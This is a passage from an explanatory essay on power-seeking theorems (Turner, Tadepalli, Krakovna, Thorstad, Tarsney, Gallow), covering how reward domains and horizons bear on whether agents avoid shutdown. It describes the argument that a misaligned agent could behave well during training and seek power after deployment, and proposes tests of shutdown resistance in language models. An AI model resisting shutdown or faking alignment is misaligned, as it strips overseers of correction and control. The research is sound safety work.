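| States | 1/2 | 9/10 |
| State–action pairs | 1/5 | 9/10 |

A near-myopic agent with reward over states compares two next states, death and the ladder, so it is equally likely to choose either. With reward over state–action pairs, it compares five actions, four of which kill it. A very patient agent compares nine rooms against one death state, and giving each of these states the same number of actions doesn't change that nine-to-one ratio.

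With reward over state–action pairs, changing only the discount factor can reverse the majority. The probability of going down changes continuously from 1/5 to 9/10 as γ rises from 0 to 1, so it passes 1/2 at some γ in between. With reward over states, no majority favors death in the first place.

The same split appears for agents that choose at random. An agent that picks a random first action survives with probability 1/5, while one that picks a random place to end up, and knows how to get there, survives with probability 9/10. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination. An agent that always goes down survives under every input, so an agent can preserve its options without responding to its input.

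### The screen at step 1,000

Suppose the reward now depends only on what the agent observes at step 1,000, and the agent can bring about whichever reachable observation has the highest reward. Turner and Tadepalli divide the reachable observations into those the agent can see only by leaving the first room and all the others. If the first group is at least n times as large as the second, at least n relabellings favour leaving for each one that favours staying. For example, with 50,500 observations that require leaving and 1,000 that don't, n is 50, because the theorem rounds the ratio down.

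Turner and Tadepalli don't count the observations, but they argue that the ratio is enormous because an agent that leaves can see other rooms and reach many more combinations of score and inventory. An agent could also leave the room, come back and wait, and then see a screen that it could have reached without leaving. Turner and Tadepalli count these screens as staying, so they can only underestimate how often the agent leaves.

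The length of the run takes the place of the discount factor here. After one step, the agent is still in the first room, so no reachable observation requires leaving and there can be no tendency to leave. By step 1,000, the agent has had time to reach many other rooms. But an exhaustive search for the best final observation would have to compare 5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁹⁹, sequences of actions, so a real agent has to learn from a tiny sample of them.

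### Four items and an agent that can explore

A reward function that gives every screen an unrelated value would look like random noise to a person. Turner and Tadepalli therefore also consider a simpler kind, which adds up fixed values for the items shown in the final inventory, such as 5 for a sword and 2 for a key. With four kinds of item (keys, swords, torches and amulets), there are only four numbers to relabel.

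The first room contains only a key. If the agent leaves, it can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that a perfect maximiser is threefold retargetable towards leaving. Suppose the agent could finish with only one item, and the four weights were positive and different. The key would then be best in a quarter of the relabellings, and an item outside the room would be best in the rest. If the agent can carry several items, it leaves in even more relabellings, because a key and a sword together are worth more than a key alone.

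The environment and run length are the same as before, but relabelling items instead of screens reduces the guaranteed majority from an enormous ratio to three to one.

The proposition covers all weights, but the last step of the proof establishes it only for positive ones. If all the weights are negative, the best final inventory is an empty one, which the agent can have without leaving. The maximiser in the proof would still usually leave, but only because it picks at random among all screens with an empty inventory, and most of those are outside. A learner with no reason to leave might never leave.

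Even with positive weights, the result requires an algorithm that can find the items. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm published in 2015, scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, which means it never picked up the first key. Changing the weights would therefore not change what it experienced in training, so, like the stubborn chooser, it would learn the same behaviour for every set of weights and never leave the room.

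An algorithm that could explore the three rooms to the right would find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if it stays in the first room when a key is worth 5 and a sword 2, swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword. This argument is relevant to algorithms that collect only the more valuable item, because an optimal agent would collect both under either set of values. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that returns to places it has reached and explores from there, to be even more retargetable because it can discover far more of the level. They base these claims on the algorithms' published results and did not train agents on the relabelled rewards.

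Some weights have to be excluded even if the agent explores well. If every item is worth 0, relabelling the weights changes nothing, so an agent that learns to stay put without any reward will stay put across the whole orbit. The theorem requires the tendency to hold in every orbit. Turner and Tadepalli avoid this problem in the four-room example by requiring the weights to be positive and different.

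Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms are usually more retargetable, because people value algorithms that can learn many different tasks. Whether the training of today's AI systems is retargetable in this sense is a separate empirical question.

### Rewards built from features

In January 2022, Turner analysed rewards built from features more generally. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a situation, such as the number of points scored in a football game. Real reward functions nearly always depend on features, because nobody can choose a separate value for each of a trillion states.

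Defining reward over features can strengthen or weaken the tendency to preserve options. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can settle in one of two places on the left or one of three on the right. If reward depends on the individual place and all five values differ, the right is best in three-fifths of relabellings, though the proven bound is one-half. Reward could instead depend only on the shape drawn on the floor. The left has a triangle, the right has a circle and a star, and the remaining places have no shape. If the three shapes have different positive values, the right is best in two-thirds of relabellings.

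Defining reward over some other features removes the majority. Suppose 1,000 lasting states follow from survival and one from death. If reward is defined over states, relabellings favour survival by 1,000 to one. If reward depends only on whether the agent is alive, there are just two values to relabel, one for being alive and one for being dead, and half of the relabellings favour death.

Some features don't match the symmetry of the environment. Suppose an agent starts at the origin of a grid and reward is a weighted sum of its x and y coordinates. Going left lets it settle at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and going right lets it settle at (1, 0) or (1, 1). The two sides are mirror images, but one side can still be better throughout an orbit. With weights of 3 and 1, the best place on the right is worth 4 and the best on the left is worth −3. Swapping the weights still makes the right better, by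 4 to −1. With weights of −3 and −1, the left is better under both orders. These two orbits favour opposite sides, so neither side is better for most reward functions.

The theorem applies to a restricted set of goals only if relabelling turns each goal in the set that favours the smaller side into another goal in the set. This is the second condition in the definition of n-fold retargetability. Turner gave a contrived example in which it could fail. A green pixel appears whenever the agent has sought power, and every goal that people would specify gives zero utility if that pixel appears. Relabelling could produce goals that reward power-seeking, but nobody would specify them, so they would not be in the set.

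Turner also considered an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II against an opponent with a fixed strategy and receives a weighted sum of its final resources as reward. If at least one weight is positive, he expected training to produce agents that stay alive and gather that resource. If all the weights are negative, he expected the agent to use up its resources, collect no more and be indifferent to losing. If all the weights are zero, the agent learns nothing.

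A commenter objected that an agent starting with many resources might want to cripple its opponent, or build more infrastructure, so that it could get rid of its resources faster. Turner agreed that this could happen in other games, but said that StarCraft II players start with too little for it to matter. Depending on the environment, then, even an agent that wants to own nothing can have reason to seek power first.

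### The cases Turner and Tadepalli set aside

Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. They list three situations in which the results either don't apply or don't worry them.

- **The AI shares human interests.** People would want a robot that makes maps to prevent itself from being deactivated, for example. Turner and Tadepalli add that nobody yet knows how to align highly intelligent agents.
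- **The AI's decisions aren't retargetable.** The theorem then gives no reason to expect power-seeking, though the agent might seek power for some other reason.
- **The AI's decisions are retargetable over actions only.** Relabelling can change which action the agent takes, but can't redirect it towards different final outcomes.

They consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful. In the ladder example, getting the greedy agent to a particular room would require putting the right reward on each action along the way. An agent retargetable over final outcomes needs only a reward for the room and can work out the route itself, including the first step down the ladder that keeps it alive.

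## What the counts do and do not predict about trained AI systems

Suppose most reward functions make it optimal for a robot to avoid shutdown. To conclude that a robot somebody actually trains will probably avoid shutdown, we need three further premises:

- The robot is about equally likely to end up with any member of an orbit as its goal.
- The robot has a goal, and its reward function describes that goal.
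- The options the robot faces differ in the way the theorems require.

To conclude that the robot is dangerous, we also need to show that staying on is linked to taking power from people. Critics have challenged each of these steps, and several of their objections depend on what the reward is defined over or on the horizon.

### Are all relabellings equally likely?

Turner and colleagues say that without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions. They acknowledge that we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that reward functions without bad incentives may be hard to specify. In the comments under *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner said that he wasn't making claims about which variants of a reward function people would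 be likely to choose.

We can work out how selective designers would have to be. Suppose that, within an orbit, n members favour avoiding shutdown for each one that favours shutdown, and that designers are w times as likely to pick any given member that favours shutdown as any given member that favours avoiding it. The probability that they pick a goal that favours avoiding shutdown is then n/(n + w). In the grid world with eleven states, n is 10, so this probability falls to 50% at w = 10 and to about 9% at w = 100. When n is astronomically large, it may seem that no realistic degree of selectivity could offset it.

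The philosopher David Thorstad denies this. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he objects that the theorems are "designer-neutral", meaning that they describe what would happen if nobody applied any judgement, whereas we want to know what will happen given the choices people make. His later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a man who could help, rob, blackmail or murder an old lady, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. A crime is the best option in three-quarters of the relabellings. If he could also commit a thousand other crimes, the share would be 99.9%, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Whatever gave the man his values responds to harm and not to the number of harmful options, so in the formula w grows with n.

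Thorstad also argues that we can't predict how an agent will act by relabelling its values, because it acts on the values it has. The count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the relabelled values, for example after slightly different training. He thinks this is implausible for a superintelligent agent, which would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

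The dispute is about what training makes agents care about, which can differ from what they understand. Thorstad's evidence includes a conversation with the language model GPT-4o. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan when someone described it, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do over a long task.

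Tarsney uses the count more modestly. If agents with most possible goals would seek power, power-seeking is a default that developers have to train away. If it is also hard to check before deployment that they have succeeded, they shouldn't be extremely confident that the tendency is gone. This argument requires only that the relabellings favouring power-seeking keep a substantial share of the probability, not that all relabellings are equally likely. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance of power-seeking would be alarming for the first superintelligent agent. He considers it an open question whether alignment is hard.

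### Counting sheep in Dreamland

Thorstad also objects to what is being counted, with an example in which engineers replace a robot's single "off" state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The robot can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave, and all it does there is count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the robot could do elsewhere, so most reward functions over states favour entering it at any discount factor. If Dreamland has 97 lasting states, there are three outside, and the rewards all differ, a robot that maximises average reward would enter for 97% of relabellings.

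If we accept this prediction, we can easily remove the danger by telling robots about Dreamland. If we reject it because any sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states equally, we give up the assumption behind the original count. The agent might also place equal value on the many states that follow from avoiding shutdown.

The count could include only differences that plausible goals would track, as with the log in Turner's debate with ofer. Many goals distinguish a world with a cure for cancer from one without it, but hardly any distinguish the 40th sheep from the 41st. Under that rule, survival can still have more outcomes than shutdown. But someone has to decide which goals are plausible, because the theorems don't specify them.

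### Does reward describe the agent's goal?

In the note he added to his post in May 2023, Turner called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" for three reasons: reward functions are not goals, real policies are not optimal, and reward usually serves to supply *policy gradients*, the adjustments that training makes to a network.

Suppose a network can go left or right, and a single adjustable number sets the probability of each. The number starts at 0, which makes them equally likely. The network goes right and receives a reward of 1. A standard update with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the number by 0.05, and the probability of going right rises from 50% to about 51.2%. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 52.5%. The reward determines the size of the adjustment, and the process doesn't require the network to represent or want the reward.

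The network also learns only from rewards that it receives. If it never reaches some places in training, as with DQN in Montezuma's Revenge, swapping the rewards of those places can change the optimal policy without changing the trained network.

Turner later agreed with a critic of his early work that it had been misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He still found the theorems interesting, but as results about the utility functions an agent might use in its own planning. On this view, the reward domain is whatever the agent distinguishes when it plans, and the horizon is how far ahead it plans. Neither has to match the reward function or discount factor used in training.

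On this view the mathematics still applies, but how training produces such internal goals remains an open question. Turner and Tadepalli had speculated that different reward settings would train different goals into an advanced agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, relabelling the reward might redirect the agent even though it doesn't pursue reward itself. Thorstad replies that this speculation goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own detailed argument.

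*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers part of an explanation for how training could lead to power-seeking. Suppose an agent has acquired a far-reaching goal that its supervisors don't share. If it expects them to penalise bad behaviour, it will behave well during training and earn high reward, which will reinforce the goal that motivated the good behaviour. Once the agent detects that training is over, it could seek power more openly.

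The argument explains how such a goal could survive training, but it doesn't show how common such goals are at the outset. It also applies only to agents with long horizons, because an agent that cares only about its current task has no reason to behave well now to gain power after deployment.

### Goals that training leaves open

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to extend the counting argument to learned goals. They call a goal *training-compatible* if it makes the trained agent's action the best in every state the agent visited during training.

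One example is the game CoinRun, in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both training-compatible, meaning that both goals fit the rewards the agent received. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran to the end instead of to the coin.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a reward function over states, drawn uniformly from those compatible with its training. They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Neither the shutdown state nor any state the agent could reach by carrying on appeared in training. Training therefore does not constrain the values of these states, and swapping them always gives another training-compatible goal.

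The agent receives the shutdown state's reward once, and then the episode ends, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. Let V be the discounted number of visits to one such state, with a visit at the next step counted as 1. If V is above 1 and shutdown is optimal, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than the other state. Swapping the two rewards means shutdown is no longer optimal, because the agent can collect the higher reward V times by continuing. If n states have V above 1, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, ignoring ties.

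Suppose carrying on leads into a row of 1,000 rooms, one step apart, and the agent can stay in any of them. Going to the room d steps away and staying there gives V = γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ).

| γ | Rooms with V above 1 | Guaranteed share that avoids shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 22 | 95.7% |
| 0.99 | 459 | 99.8% |

This guarantee depends on the sign of the rewards as well as on the discount factor. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative, which matters because shutdown ends the rewards. If every reward lies between −2 and −1 and γ is 0.9, shutting down gives a return of at least −2, while carrying on forever gives at most −10, so every relabelling favours shutdown. In the theorems of Turner and colleagues, "off" is a state that gives its reward forever, so adding the same amount to every reward makes no difference.

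The other assumptions are also strong. If developers include shutdowns in the training, the value of being off can no longer be swapped freely. The uniform draw also again assumes that relabellings are equally likely, though only for states outside training. CoinRun gives a reason to doubt this assumption, since "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both extend a familiar feature to new levels. If we swap the values of two unseen states, "reach the coin" might become "reach the coin, except in this one level". That goal fits the training data equally well, but a network is unlikely to learn it.

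*The Veto Variable* (2026) objects that Krakovna and Kramar's result still relies on an idealisation, because it replaces the assumption of optimality with one of compatibility with training. The result does show that good behaviour on other tasks does not necessarily determine how an agent will respond to shutdown. Its percentages are only as reliable as its assumption of a uniform draw.

### Options that power cannot rank

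Even if an agent's goal were random, the count would help predict its choice only when one option is clearly more powerful than the other. Tarsney studies when this is the case, using undiscounted utilities over the final outcomes of a decision tree. He describes an option by the set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that the agent could bring about after choosing it.

An agent with random utilities is more likely to choose one option than another if the first offers every lottery the second does and at least one more. If the first extends the second's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, whatever the agent's goal. Tarsney suggests that survival usually has such an advantage over death, because a living agent could get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. This assumes that outcomes don't include the agent's actions.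 If utility is defined over action histories, doing nothing and being dead can be different outcomes, so survival may not offer every outcome that death does.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all the options in a way that predicts what random agents will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

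An agent that finds one outcome terrible (0) and the others perfect (1) gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and the others worthless gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. We would need to know which kind of agent is more common to say which option is more powerful in a predictive sense. Relabelling never turns one kind into the other, so it can't show which is more common.

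Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more when an agent has a chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option has a higher expected utility than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He expects this to matter for superhuman systems that could realistically gain such control, but much less in a world where many agents limit each other's power.

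Even then, the risk an agent will accept depends on its goal. Suppose that if the agent does nothing, all ten outcomes are equally likely, and that a failed bid for absolute power leads to its worst outcome. For the agent with one perfect outcome, doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.1, so it will try if the chance of success is above 10%. For the agent with one terrible outcome, doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.9, so it needs a chance above 90%. Discounting would make both agents more reluctant if gaining power took many steps.

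### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers random desires about whole worlds, including the choices the agent makes in them. This domain is close to action histories, and there is no discount factor. He finds that in a one-off decision between any two acts, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either one. The same tie appeared for action histories in the two-button game. With more than two acts, or several stages, he finds three biases.

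An act that leaves less to chance is more often the best of three or more acts, and also more often the worst, because the expected utility of a riskier act is an average over several worlds and so is rarely extreme. The three acts in Gallow's illustration have about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen.

Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. It could end up in three worlds, two of which follow from keeping its desires. If the three worlds' values are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

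**Having more choices later.** Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With five prizes, each equally likely to be the best, the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5, because waiting is better unless the first prize is the best. This doesn't contradict the tie over action histories, which required the agent to have the same number of actions left after either choice. Here, taking a prize ends the agent's choices, as when the buttons jammed.

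Gallow warns that a bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards survival. In his example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice once more. If the values of the five possible worlds are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, an agent that plans ahead pulls the trigger at the first step with probability 63%. This is because roulette usually leads to another choice, whereas the safe option keeps the agent alive but leads to only one world.

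Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false. He found no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement or gathering resources. Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than this suggests, because both find that random agents tend to favour options that leave more choices open later. Tarsney gets a stronger result for survival because in his model a living agent can bring about the same outcome as if it were dead, while in Gallow's model different choices always lead to different worlds.

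### From open options to power over people

An agent that avoids shutdown or keeps its options open doesn't necessarily want to control anyone. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Showing that AI could be catastrophic would require showing that agents are likely to pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. The theorems are about which option is best and don't establish how far an agent will go.

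Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when or why power-seeking would disempower others. Tarsney shows that it doesn't have to. If friends ordering pizza would each accept any topping anyone else suggested, each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Gallow argues that even then, removing humans might leave an agent with fewer choices, since other agents tend to force it to make more decisions.

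The two agents in the maze tended to gain POWER at each other's expense, but they shared a confined space, and one had trained against the other's fixed policy. How often an AI system would gain options at people's expense depends on the environment, so we can't determine it by counting goals.

### What experiments on language models would need to vary

According to *The Veto Variable*, power-seeking has been proved or measured in three settings: optimal policies, learned goals under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, and small grid worlds. The paper leaves open whether the most advanced trained models represent shutdown as undesirable.

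A test of whether a language model resists shutdown would bear most directly on the theorems if it varied the horizon and what the objective is about. Suppose a model is sorting files when it is told that it will be switched off. Experimenters could vary how many files remain, from none to a thousand. They could also compare an objective about an outcome ("all the files should be sorted by tonight") with one about the model's own conduct ("sort files in this order until someone stops you"). In another condition, a different program would finish the job after the shutdown.

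If the model resists shutdown because staying on is useful for its objective, it should interfere more often when more work remains, and less often when another program will finish the work or when its instructions already allow for being stopped. If it interferes just as often with no files left, another explanation is more likely, such as imitation of stories about AI or a misreading of the instructions. We can't distinguish between these explanations from a single rate of resistance.

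Such an experiment would still give the model its goal in a prompt, so it could show whether the model works out that staying on is useful for that goal, but not which goals a model gets from training when the prompt states none. To study that, experimenters would have to train several models on different rewards, including some that concern outcomes and some that concern the model's own actions, and then test them all in the same new situation.
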